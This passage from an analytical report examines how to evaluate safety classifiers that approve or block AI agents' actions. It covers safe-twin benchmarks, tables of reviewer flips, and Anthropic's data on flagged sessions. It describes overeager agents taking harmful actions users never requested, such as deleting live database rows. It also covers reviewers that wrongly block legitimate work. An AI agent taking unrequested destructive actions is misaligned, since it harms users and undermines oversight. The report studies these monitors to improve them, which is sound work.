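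Planted harmless cases should closely resemble the dangerous ones, or a filter could tell them apart by superficial features. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks with a "safe twin". The user's request, the files and the command are the same, but the program that the command runs contains harmless code, so blocking the twin is always a false alarm.

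With known labels for both kinds of case, a team can judge flips in either direction. Jing and colleagues also tested what happens when a second reviewer has to agree before an action goes ahead. They used 1,215 requests whose right answers came from access-control software. Adding a reviewer can only produce new blocks:

| Original reviewer | Added reviewer | Flips | Corrections | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
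| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | 268 | 260 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS Safeguard | 172 | 1 | 171 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | 109 | 0 | 109 |

The flip rates are 22%, 14% and 9%. One of the first two changes removes nearly all the wrongful approvals and the other mostly blocks legitimate work, but a team that saw only the flip rates might think they had similar effects. Qwen3.5-27B made only one wrongful approval on its own, so a second reviewer had almost nothing to correct.

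Planted labels can still be disputed. In one of OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer allowed about a tenth of the supposedly dangerous actions, mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to block. Trębacz and colleagues report that researchers often agreed with those ratings.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. It included only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A language model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database.

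At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious harm and were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common. This could happen if the systems also flagged many sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous attempt. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the number of sessions in each mode and the share its systems flagged.

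Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious damage. But auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances per session to do harm. The net effect is unknown.

The model's grades depend on what counts as asking for an action. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) contains a stricter written rule for a different kind of audit. Under that rule, a plain "go ahead" authorises what the agent has just proposed, but a question, silence or approval of some other piece of work doesn't. If clicking "approve" counted as "go ahead", many of the harmful actions in the manual sessions would not be counted. Anthropic had good reason to count them, because it wanted to measure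 harm that manual approval failed to prevent. But people who didn't know which mode each session had used should check a sample of the grades.

No session ran in both modes, so the comparison can't show which decisions flipped. It compares outcomes in two groups of sessions, and it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had assigned the modes at random and graded a random sample of all sessions.

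### Combining the estimates

The published figures measure different things:

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | 200 times fewer interruptions | work saved |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 0.9% of user-approved requests denied | changed decisions, in one direction |
| Trębacz and colleagues | 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions denied | the reviewer's right decisions on dangerous cases |
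| Anthropic | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions | false alarms, if the blocked actions were harmless |
| Anthropic | 17% of 52 overeager actions allowed | the classifier's misses |
| Anthropic | 800 and 6 among 1,053 commands | corrections and new errors on dangerous cases |
| Anthropic | 6.3% and 2.4% of flagged sessions | harmful outcomes in two different groups |

Only the tester study counts corrections and new errors from replacing a person with a classifier. To extend it to ordinary work, a team needs the share of actions that are dangerous (π), the costs of a wrongful block (a) and a missed danger (b), and the rate at which people and the classifier block harmless actions:

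average gain per action = π × b × (increase in share of dangers caught) − (1 − π) × a × (increase in share of harmless actions blocked)

For a rough illustration, take the 75-point increase from the tester study and Anthropic's 0.4% false positive rate, and suppose that people never refuse a harmless action. For every 100,000 actions:

| Dangerous actions | Extra dangers caught | Extra harmless actions blocked | The classifier is better if a missed danger is worse than a wrongful block by a factor of |
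|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 400 | 53 or more |
| 100 | 75 | 400 | 5.3 or more |
| 1,000 | 754 | 396 | 0.5 or more |

The classifier may be better even in the first row. Deleting a live database could easily be 53 times as bad as a wrongful block, after which Anthropic says the agent usually needs only one retry. The assumption about people is probably also too generous. Anthropic reports that users refuse 3% of permission prompts, and some of those refusals must be mistakes. If people wrongly refused at least 0.4% of harmless actions, the classifier would be better no matter how bad a harmful action is compared with a wrongful block.

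The inputs aren't well matched, though, because the 0.4% comes from Anthropic's employees in March, while the 75 points comes from paid testers and a later version of the classifier. Real dangers are also likely to be less obvious than the planted commands, so both catch rates could be lower in practice.

A company could get better data by keeping a random share of sessions on manual approval and running the classifier on them without enforcing its decisions. Each real request would then have both a human decision and a classifier decision. Reviewers could label a sample of the disagreements in each direction, along with some requests that both approved. The company could also plant pairs of dangerous and harmless commands to cover cases too rare to appear in the sample.
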